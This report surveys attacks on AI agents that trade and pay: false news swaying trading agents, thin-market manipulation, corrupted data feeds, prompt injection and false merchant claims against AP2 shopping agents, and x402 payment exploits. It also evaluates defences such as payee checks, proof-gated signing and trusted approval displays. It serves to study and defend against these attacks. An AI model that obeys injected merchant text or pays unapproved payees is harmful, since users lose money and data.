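
Users may not notice when an agent gets them a poor deal. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell for its staff in an office marketplace. The agents completed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less per item on average, and people with the weaker one did not clearly detect their disadvantage. This disadvantage didn't require anyone to lie, but users who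 miss an ordinary bad deal may also miss a dishonest one.

### False news and trading agents

Traders have long been vulnerable to false news. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. A language-model agent can react to such a post without any person reading it, and the post need not come from a well-known source.

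Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it market data and news for 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's decision to buy, sell or hold, or the number of shares. False or slanted information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions. Some of the misleading texts also told the agent to decide on the supplied figures alone, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. But plain false news, with no instruction, succeeded most often, at 79%. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, succeeded on all 15 stocks every time.

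Removing the named source or the "breaking" label from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim was the same. A fraudster can add these details for free, and genuine urgent news contains them too, so a filter that blocked stories containing them would also block true reports.

Stronger models helped only partly. Against a selection of the most effective attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5 in 45%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that carried a warning label, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Developers have since released stronger models than these.

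False information can let an attacker choose an agent's trades, and the owner bears the result, which may be a loss or a gain. The researchers tested their agent on two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowing. Repeated false reports of an arrest left it $309 worse off on average than without them, and $799 worse off on the worst stock. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off because prices happened to rise, but with deeper temporary losses along the way.

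The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. In another experiment, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

The attacker needs a way to profit from the trades. Wang and Saxena estimate that one false post could make each affected agent trade about $16,000 of stock, but that the resulting price movement would cost the agent only $5 to $20. The scheme becomes more attractive if many agents react together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, warns that agents built on similar models may trade alike and amplify price movements. The attacker could also profit by targeting thinly traded assets, because a small order can move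 the price a long way.

### A worked example in a thin market

Suppose a token normally sells for $1.00 and few people trade it. An attacker has quietly bought 9,000 tokens at that price. Only 1,000 more are on sale, half at $1.10 and half at $1.30, and the attacker buys them all for $1,200. The latest price is now $1.30, a rise of 30%. An agent that follows trends treats the rise as a sign of demand. The attacker offers all 10,000 tokens at $1.30, and the agent buys them for $13,000.

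The attacker spent $10,200 and received $13,000, a profit of $2,800. When the price falls back to $1.00, the agent's owner has tokens worth $10,000 and has lost $3,000. The other $200 went to the people who sold tokens to the attacker above the usual price.

If the agent does not buy, the attacker still has 10,000 tokens that cost $10,200, and would lose $200 by selling them at $1.00 each. Ignoring fees, the scheme is therefore profitable on average if the agent buys more than once in 15 attempts. In practice, selling so many tokens in a thin market would probably push the price below $1.00, increasing both the owner's loss and the attacker's risk.

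Every price in this example is genuine because somebody paid it. An agent that checked the price only against a second data provider would find nothing wrong. The trading volume is more revealing, since only 1,000 tokens changed hands while the price rose.

An attacker who knows what makes an agent buy can choose when it buys. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) describes this attack on agents that trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. The attacker studies the agent's visible orders to infer its rules, supplies an input that triggers a purchase in a rarely traded contract, and then sells to the agent at an inflated price.

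### Corrupted data feeds

An attacker who can alter the data an agent receives does not have to move the market. The idea predates language models. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to a market data stream could control the actions of earlier trading programs.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents on a month of past US share prices, starting each with $5,000. In one test they replaced the agent's price tool with a false one that showed Microsoft shares falling by 61% to $200 and Apple shares by 60% to $100. The agent treated the crash as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the tool showed a recovery and the agent sold everything. On the third day it acted as if it still owned the Apple shares.

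The largest loss came from false information about the agent's own account. The team made one agent's records show that it always held a certain stock, no matter how much it had sold. The agent kept selling, and because its account allowed it to sell borrowed shares, its bet against the stock grew while the market rose. It lost 61% of its money. A different agent, whose records always showed that it held none of a stock, kept buying and earned slightly more than it would have without the attack, because prices were rising.

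Anyone can post false news, but the attacks on prices and account records require control of a tool or system the agent relies on. Fake news did less damage than those attacks in the same tests, cutting one agent's return for the month from 11.59% to 5.26%.

### Where agents do better than people

An agent can check its hundredth charge against its receipts as carefully as its first, even when the charge is a tenth of a cent and no person would bother to check it. GPT-6 Astra faced 127 traps in the Agent Money Benchmark and fell for none. Agents also seem careful with secrets. In Wu and colleagues' tests, they never gave a scam site a password, code or recovery phrase that the user had supplied with the request.

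Agents can also contact more sellers than a shopper would have patience for. In the Magentic market, the better models did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they asked about requirements that the rule ignored. With ideal search results, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome.

But most models made little use of this ability. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on a longer list, and longer lists tended to make the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Similarly, two models in the scam-site tests were allowed to consult other websites but never did in 100 runs.

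Direct comparisons with people are rare, and the scam-site tests included no human shoppers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares GPT-5.1 agents with human data in markets where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer can't tell, as with many car repairs. In single encounters, the agents were much less successful than people at cooperating. In repeated encounters, sellers got away with widespread fraud because the buying agents looked mostly at the price.

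## What do signed agent payments prove, and what do they leave open?

A merchant or bank that receives a payment from an agent usually cannot tell what the user asked the agent to do. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give them signed evidence of those instructions. The user, or an agent acting for the user, signs mandates that state what to buy and how to pay, and the companies involved check the mandates before any money moves.

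A valid signature shows that someone with the right key authorised the transaction and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the decision behind it was sound. If a fraudster misleads the agent while it is choosing a product, the user may approve a mandate for the wrong purchase, and every later signature check will succeed.

### How AP2 works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its original roadmap limited the first version, v0.1, to purchases made with cards and similar payment methods while the user was present. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made in the user's absence and new protections against the reuse of old mandates. It also replaced the intent, cart and payment mandates with two, one for the checkout and one for the payment. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry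 body for login standards, whose working groups will continue to develop it.

The protocol has five roles, and one company may fill several of them. The shopping agent finds products and assembles the order. The merchant supplies the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and issues a token for a particular purchase. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reviews and approves a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows a language model to run any role except the trusted surface, and it requires every party to check mandates with deterministic software.

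AP2's *Flow Examples* set out a purchase with the user present in roughly these steps:

1. The agent assembles an order with the merchant, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate tells the merchant what the user is buying. The payment mandate tells the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor how much the user will pay and by what means.
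3. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order. Both return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different string. If a thief attached the payment mandate for a $50 camera to an order for a $500 one, the hashes would not match and the payment should fail. Each company normally sees only the mandate it needs, but an investigator can use the hash to match the two mandates in a dispute.

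A closed mandate authorises one final order. A user who will be absent signs open mandates, which set conditions for an order that does not exist yet. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available conditions, which include limits on the payee, the amount of a payment and the total budget. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the tickets go on sale, the agent creates closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates and check that the order meets the conditions. If a condition remains unresolved, either of them can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order.

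Software can easily check the $1,000 limit, but it can check whether a seat is close to the stage only if someone has defined "close" precisely, for example by listing acceptable rows. The agent must use its judgement for anything the conditions leave out.

The signature also does not have to come from a key the user holds. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user if the merchant and the credential provider have put that company on a list of trusted providers. In that case, the mandate is the company's assurance that the user agreed.

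### Changing the purchase before anyone signs

In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Gupta published *Whispers of Wealth*, the first study to red-team AP2 (attack it to find its weaknesses). They built a shopping agent for AP2 v0.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, which it never did without the instruction. In another test, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded in two trials out of ten. The study shows that the attacks can work, but ten trials of a single request give only a rough idea of how often.

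Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) followed in September with a much larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran the sample code for v0.2, although their paper still uses the older names for the mandates. In their experiments, the user, the agent and the wallet were honest, and a dishonest merchant carried out the attack through text in its listing. They call such attacks Whispers and divide them into three families.

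| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the order, for example by adding an item, raising a price or paying someone else | 56% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim that leads the agent to a more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

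The Vault Whisper attack works because the agent requests payment methods by sending the wallet an email address, and the sample wallet returns the methods for any address it receives. The attack exposes a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not the full card number, and moves no money by itself. Mandates can't prevent it because the lookup happens before there is an order to sign.

Branded Whisper leaves evidence in the order, which may contain a product that the merchant never displayed or a price that differs from the listing. The signatures are still valid because they cover whatever the order contains, but software can find the difference by comparing the order with the listing.

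Selection Whisper is factual deception and leaves no such trace. The merchant might claim that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. An agent that believes this orders a real product at its displayed price, so the order matches the listing. The false claim is in the product description, which the mandates do not cover. A user who is present still has to approve the order, but the approval covers the product the agent chose, not the cheaper one it passed over.

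The three headline rates can't be used to rank the attacks by danger. The researchers reworded Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper over three rounds and reported the final success rates. Vault Whisper had risen from 32% to 90% and Branded Whisper from 14% to 56%. The rate for Selection Whisper came from a newer model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they used for the other two, it succeeded only 23.3% of the time. They also counted a Selection Whisper attack as successful once the agent recommended the promoted product, even if no purchase followed.

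#### Which models resisted

Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models in the study, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the false claim 67.1% of the time. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant or suggest a third product. Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may not describe the agents people use now. Still, Claude Opus 5's behavior shows that a model can check a merchant's claim instead of accepting it.

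A model that usually resisted instructions could still be misled by false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim with the same aim in 9 of 32. The scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is only approximate.

The team also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the misleading sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12. It never did so when the page lacked the sentence. On the assistant's premium model, the attack worked in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the two failures, the model correctly identified the text as a test of its resistance to prompt injection, so it could recognise the attack but usually didn't. The samples are small, but they suggest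 that the assistant filtered what users typed but not what it fetched from the web, where merchants' text normally comes from.

### What A-VIP blocks and what it only flags

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds a separate check for each family of attack. To counter Vault Whisper, it stops the agent from naming a customer. The wallet instead identifies the user from the login session and issues a single-use token that works only for one order and one merchant. The researchers accept that the wallet could stop the leak more simply by refusing to look up any account except the one logged in. Tying the token to one merchant also prevents other merchants from reusing it.

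A-VIP defends against Branded Whisper by recording the products and prices the merchant displayed and comparing them with the signed order. It rejects the order if it contains an item the merchant did not show, a changed price, too large a quantity, a total that does not add up, or a different payee. In the tests, these comparisons caught every type of altered order and blocked no legitimate ones. Rewording the attack doesn't help the merchant, because the comparison ignores the description text.

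All 68 orders that resulted from successful Selection attacks passed the same comparisons. A-VIP therefore has a further rule that requires the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest product meeting the request. The rule flagged all 68 orders, but it also flagged legitimate purchases. In a test of 24 requests for which a more expensive product was the right choice, it flagged all 16 that stated no budget and none of the eight that did.

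Asking the user to confirm a purchase helps only if the user considers it carefully, and a merchant can avoid triggering the request by matching the lowest price. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a stated budget makes confirmation unnecessary. In one place it does, but in another the user must still confirm a product within a generous budget. Under the first rule, a user who allows $500 for headphones would get no warning when a false claim leads the agent to choose a $400 pair over a $100 pair.

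The researchers reported the Vault attack to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. When they published the paper, the attack still worked on the sample code, and the Selection findings were still under review.

### Do AP2's limits contain the damage?

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the harm a misled agent can do. The agent might buy poor seats for the concert, but it should not be able to spend $1,100 or pay someone the user did not approve.

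The conditions work well against some attacks. Louck and colleagues applied two of them to orders from successful attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 orders that redirected the payment. A ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 orders that raised a product's price from $349 to $401.35. It also rejected all 567 orders for a more expensive promoted product, though a looser ceiling would have let these through. The requested-price ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an extra item, because the merchant had added the item without changing the total.

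But these conditions protect the user only if someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates both mandates without any conditions, and the accompanying software treats an empty list of conditions as satisfied. The omission is less serious in this mode because the user approves the exact order. The sample agent for purchases in the user's absence does set a list of payees and a range of amounts. Developers who start from the first sample and give the user less to review would have to add the limits themselves.

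A dishonest merchant may also be able to influence the conditions. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies these details into an open mandate, which then has an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money.

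Another part of the agent should have detected that the mandate exceeded the request, but a software update had loosened its instructions. The user sees the extra $30 described as headroom for the checkout and approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment satisfies every condition. The researchers propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, flag any missing payee restriction and reject a ceiling above the user's own limit.

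AP2's protection against double spending is also weaker than its designers' view of agents would suggest. An agent must not use an open mandate for a second order until it receives a rejection of the first. If a hijacked agent breaks this rule, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may refuse the overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to. If none of them refused, an agent with a $1,000 limit could spend $3,000 by placing $1,000 orders at the same time with three ticket sellers that met the mandate's conditions.

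### Forty-eight threats

The camera purchase is one of five demonstrations in an analysis of v0.2 by Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the software company Intuit. They set out to cover the whole protocol, whereas earlier work had looked at parts of v0.1. Debi and colleagues tested prompt injection, and Lan and colleagues found that attackers could reuse mandates or attach them to a different transaction.

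Aviv's team identified 48 threats and scored each for five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. The score averages two numbers out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw as ordinary software security experts would judge it and one for how far the use of agents makes it worse. The team then multiplied the average by 0.97 because it was assessing demonstrations, not attacks that criminals had carried out. For misleading text that reaches the agent before anyone signs, the calculation is:

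(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight of the 48 threats reached the high band (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one arrangement. One researcher assigned the original scores assuming no added protection, so they describe how serious a flaw could be, not how exposed a well-run service is. Eight other people then rated a sample of 25 threats and chose the same band in 111 of 120 ratings.

The other four demonstrations also leave AP2's signatures intact:

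- A merchant gives its tool almost the same name as a legitimate one that several companies share. Some requests reach the wrong tool and reveal transaction details, which the merchant uses to call functions reserved for the credential provider.
- A credential provider serves many shops but keeps all their payment tokens in one store, without recording which shop each belongs to. One shop obtains a token for a rival's customer.
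- An attacker sends the agent to an address that differs from the genuine one by a single character. The agent connects to a service that supports only v0.1 and loses the newer protections against reused mandates.
- A fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent and reports that the purchase is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The companies receiving the report do not verify it.

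The team built their own testbed because no complete public AP2 deployment existed at the time. Each attack depends on a particular weakness in how a company sets up its system, such as a loosely matched address or a shared store of tokens. The demonstrations show that these weaknesses would defeat AP2's protections, but not how many real services will have them.

### Mastercard's and Visa's protocols

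Card networks have also developed protocols. In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, an open standard it developed with Google. It records what the user authorised, which can help settle disputes. Louck and colleagues class it as a tool for checking transactions afterwards, not for preventing them. In a Selection attack, the record would probably confirm that the user authorised the purchase, but it would not cover the merchant's false claim.

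Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated programs. The agent adds a signature to its web requests, and the merchant checks it against the agent's registered public key. Each signature works only for a short time and on a particular website, so a copy is of little use later or on another site. The protocol could help shops that now block all automated visitors. But an approved agent's signature remains valid even after the agent has read a malicious product description.

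### x402 and payments for web requests

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a single web request, such as a weather forecast costing one cent. AP2 can use x402 as a payment method, but x402 alone doesn't record what the user wanted.

The agent asks a server for the data. The server replies with the status code "402 Payment Required" and a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server passes the payment to a service called a facilitator, which checks it and submits it to a blockchain. The server then sends the data. A web request takes a fraction of a second, but a blockchain payment takes longer to become final, so the server has to decide when to trust the payment.

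*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes three attacks that let the attacker or others get a service without paying. In the first, the server sends the data before the payment is final, and the blockchain later drops the payment. This happened in up to 5.18% of requests in a simulation, but that result largely reflects the simulation's assumed 5% chance of a dropped payment. Waiting for 12 more blocks almost eliminated the problem, but the buyer would have to wait about 25 seconds for the data.

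In the second attack, a buyer sends the same payment many times at once. On a live test service, 248 of 1,000 copies obtained the data, although the buyer was charged only once on the blockchain. The third attack exploits caches, which store copies of web pages to deliver them faster to later visitors. With one common web server, all 1,000 unpaid requests received a stored copy of the paid content, but none did once the seller marked the content as not to be stored.

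The fourth attack harms the buyer. An attacker who sees the signed payment on its way to the server submits it to the blockchain first. The buyer pays, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the payment has already gone through, so the server refuses to send the data. Li and colleagues carried this out on a test network for 0.0001 of a test dollar. A dishonest seller could do the same.

Stantchev (2026) warns in *Hardening x402* that a thief could also charge a buyer twice by resubmitting an intercepted payment. The live test by Li and colleagues suggests this would not work, at least with the payment method they used, because each signed payment contains a number that the blockchain accepts only once. The seller can still lose money if someone reuses a payment, but the buyer should not be charged again.

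The remaining attack changes which seller the agent pays. As with Selection Whisper, the payment itself can be valid. Li and colleagues simulated a directory of paid services and added a single listing with a description written to appeal to agents. Three models chose it about 70% of the time. When the attacker instead added ordinary-looking fake sellers, the models chose a fake in 27.5% of cases when there was one and in 60.2% when there were five. Attacks succeeded less often in crowded categories, and least often among cryptocurrency services.

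## Which defences stop a bad payment, and what do they cost?

Several defences could have protected the firm that paid the £840 invoice. The developer could have trained the model to ignore the hidden instruction, a filter could have removed it, a deterministic check could have rejected the unfamiliar account, or the owner could have refused to approve the payment. If all of these had failed, a lower spending limit would have reduced the loss. Most of these defences also delay or block some legitimate payments.

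### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models in order to make them more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the newest models already scored so well on the usual tests that these could no longer measure improvement.

Leading models now resist most attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections matter more for an agent that pays invoices, and about one in 35 succeeded.

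The Decoder reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) lists no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

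*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, is less reassuring. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

A low success rate is less comforting when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

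P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance after 24 attempts and a 95% chance after 100.

Real attempts are not independent, because every version of an attack fails on some tasks, while on others one succeeds quickly. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, though, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the agent's tools and setting can matter as much as its model.

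A fraudster also doesn't need to keep attacking the same firm. They can send one invoice template to thousands of firms and need only a few to pay.

Choosing a resistant model costs the user little, but these figures cover injected instructions only, not factual deception.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter checks incoming text before it reaches the model and removes or blocks anything that looks like an instruction. It is cheap to run and can catch known attacks, but an attacker can reword an attack until it gets through. Bunq's filters, for example, missed the planted payment reference.

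A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine documents. New bank details in an invoice can be a warning sign, but almost every invoice contains bank details, and some suppliers do change banks. The filter would need the supplier's records to tell a genuine change from a false one, and it's simpler to check the payment itself against those records.

### Checking the payment before it goes out

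A deterministic check examines the payment call, not the invoice behind it. The order comparison in A-VIP is one such check, and a list of approved payees is a simpler one.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how much a check adds to a model's own resistance. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the test alone. To offset this conflict of interest, Uchibeke registered the analysis plan before the run finished and released the results and scoring code.

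The attacks came from a public contest between March and August 2026. Participants chatted with an agent at a live test bank and tried to make it send money to people it was not supposed to pay. No real money moved, but the prizes totalled $6,500. After Uchibeke removed empty entries and a few that contained personal information, 4,371 attack attempts from 1,128 sessions remained. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level, at which the agent had no permission to pay anyone.

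Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received either the attacker's last message alone or the whole series of messages, once with the check and once without it. Some combinations were incomplete, but 225,964 runs finished. The rules differed by level, and Uchibeke replayed each attack at the level where the attacker had tried it.

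| Level | Payments the rules allowed | Outcome | Runs with the model alone | Runs with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any payee, up to $50,000 | Agent tried to pay | 2,127 of 19,594 | 1,909 of 17,802 |
| 2 to 4 | One to three approved payees, with limits from $500 to $2,500 | Agent paid somebody | 28,521 of 76,842 | 25,370 of 69,297 |
| 2 to 4 | As above | Agent paid an unapproved payee | 140 of 76,842 | 0 of 69,297 |
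| 5 | None | Agent paid somebody | 5,362 of 22,320 | 0 of 20,109 |

Levels 2 to 4 are the real test of the check, because their rules allowed some payees and not others. Agents paid somebody in about 37% of runs in both arrangements, so the check did not get its zero by blocking every payment. It examined 25,640 transfers at these levels and stopped 187, including 148 to unapproved payees. Level 5 shows only that the software works, because the agent was instructed to call the payment tool and told that a guard would intercept the call.

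Without the check, the models paid an unapproved payee in only 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 never did. The failures came from just 24 contest sessions, one of which produced 67 of them. In most of the failures, the attacker's message contained a forged result from the bank's payee-verification tool, so the model behaved as if the bank had already approved the payee. This trick worked on seven models without the check but never worked with it in place, as the check compared the actual payee with the approved list and ignored the conversation.

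Uchibeke counts sessions rather than attempts when estimating how reliable the result of zero failures is, because attempts from the same session resemble one another. With no failures in 790 sessions, the rate per session could still be as high as 0.38%. The attackers talked to the agent directly, whereas the text in a fraudulent invoice reaches it indirectly. This difference should have little effect on a check that looks only at the payment, but it means the 0.18% doesn't estimate how often such invoices would deceive models.

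The study doesn't show how many legitimate payments a check would block, because every run began with an attack. Checking for an approved payee can also confirm only who receives the money, not whether the payment is due. At Level 4, the agent had instructions to make documented transfers to its one approved payee, and it tried to pay in 79.4% of runs.

The check adds negligible delay. It took a median of 53 milliseconds in an earlier study by Uchibeke, while the models' median time per run ranged from about 8 to 67 seconds.

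### Rules that still apply when the transaction runs

A cryptocurrency wallet needs a more elaborate check, because conditions can change between the check and the payment. For example, an attacker might raise the fee on a token or replace the code of a smart contract (a program on the blockchain).

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a guard that attaches its conditions to the transaction. The guard holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. It handles each proposal in four steps:

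1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what the wallet would gain and lose.
2. It uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to test whether the result satisfies the owner's rules at every price within 0.5% of the current one.
3. It works out minimum results, such as the least the wallet or a payee must receive, and uses the solver to prove that any outcome meeting them also satisfies the rules on losses.
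4. It signs the transaction with those minimums attached. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if the actual result falls short.

The main rule limits how much value a transaction may lose:

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

V is the value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to approved payees, and L is the part of V for which the wallet gets nothing back. An exchange of $10,000 worth of tokens may lose up to $325 to fees and price changes. Other rules restrict who can receive payments and who can withdraw tokens later, and a budget caps the total loss per session at $5,000.

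Ghosh, an independent researcher, tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful and 120 harmless.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed list of approved contracts and payees | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and rules, without attached conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full proof-gated signing | 93.6% | 97.5% |

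In 50 of the harmful scenarios, conditions changed after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50 and the fixed list missed 40, but with the full guard the attacker gained nothing in any of them. The full guard's nine failures all involved a slow drain, in which each exchange lost about 1.8%, well within the rule. The session budget kept the attacker's gain below $4,800 in each case. These results come from Ghosh's own scenarios and do not predict how the guard would perform against real thieves.

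A model that reviewed transactions did no better than the simpler checks. On a subset of 120 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped 58.3% of the attacks, whether or not it saw the simulation. The simulation led the model to refuse fewer harmless transactions, but also to approve all five attacks in which the contract changed after the simulation. Without the simulation, the model approved only two of those five.

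The test with live agents was much smaller. A Claude Opus model and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge they had found in documentation. A bridge takes tokens on one blockchain and releases equivalent ones on another. The guard's rules and the fixed list both blocked the deposit.

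The wallet would have received nothing in return during the transaction, so L equalled V, and any such deposit above about $26 breaks the main rule. A deposit to a genuine bridge would have failed in the same way, so the rules did not identify this bridge as fake. The owner would have to approve a genuine bridge in advance to use it, and the protection would then depend on the owner's list of genuine bridges.

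The guard also refused three harmless exchanges, worth about $100,000 to $117,000 each, because they might have lost more than 3% at the least favourable price. Its conditions added about 41,000 units of gas, the measure of computing work that Ethereum users pay for. If ether cost $2,500, that gas would cost from about $0.10 when the network is quiet to $3.08 when it is busy.

### Asking a person to approve

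An approval step helps only if the person approving can see the actual payment. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can present the £840 transfer as a routine payment to the usual supplier. Software outside the agent's control should therefore take the payee and the amount directly from the payment call, display them, and execute only that call. For many remote payments, European payment rules already require that the payer see the payee and the amount, and that the approval code become invalid if either changes.

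Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval system with a trusted display and measured the difference the display makes. They asked 15 language models from nine vendors to act as approvers and judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless but slightly unusual requests. The requests covered emails and files as well as payments. Each model saw every request both as the agent described it and as the trusted display showed it.

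The approver models refused 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted display. Individual models refused between 13% and 52% of attacks with the description, and at least 90% with the display.

The approvers accepted every harmless request when they saw only the agent's description, but refused 16% when they saw the trusted display. Most of these refusals were a side effect of the test. The researchers had used placeholders instead of real text in messages and files, and these appeared only on the trusted display. The approvers cited the placeholders in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

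No people took part, so the 0.98 does not measure how many attacks a business owner would catch. Even a truthful display of "£840 to account 12345678" helps only an owner who knows that the supplier uses a different account. A warning that the firm has never paid this account would probably be more useful than the account number.

Approval also takes time and attention. If the agent asks about every purchase, the user loses much of the benefit of having an agent and may begin to approve requests without reading them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with assumed levels of user fatigue. In their central case, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it always asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, though the ranking changed under other assumptions. A firm could therefore let routine payments to known suppliers go through and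 ask the owner only about new accounts and unusually large sums.

The approval must also reach the user by a route the agent cannot use. A study covered in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) found that an approval code offers little protection if it goes to a mailbox the agent can read.

### Limiting the damage

A spending cap limits the loss from a bad payment that gets past the other defences. Insurance or collateral may later repay some of that loss.

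Suppose an agent comes across malicious text 1,000 times a month, 1% of these exposures lead to a bad payment, and a cap limits each payment to £50. If every bad payment reaches the cap and each successful attack causes only one, the expected monthly loss is:

1,000 × 0.01 × £50 = £500

With no cap and bad payments of £840 each, the expected loss would be £8,400. Halving the success rate would reduce the loss as much as halving the cap. But the user can set the cap exactly and can only estimate the success rate, which may change whenever attackers find a new trick.

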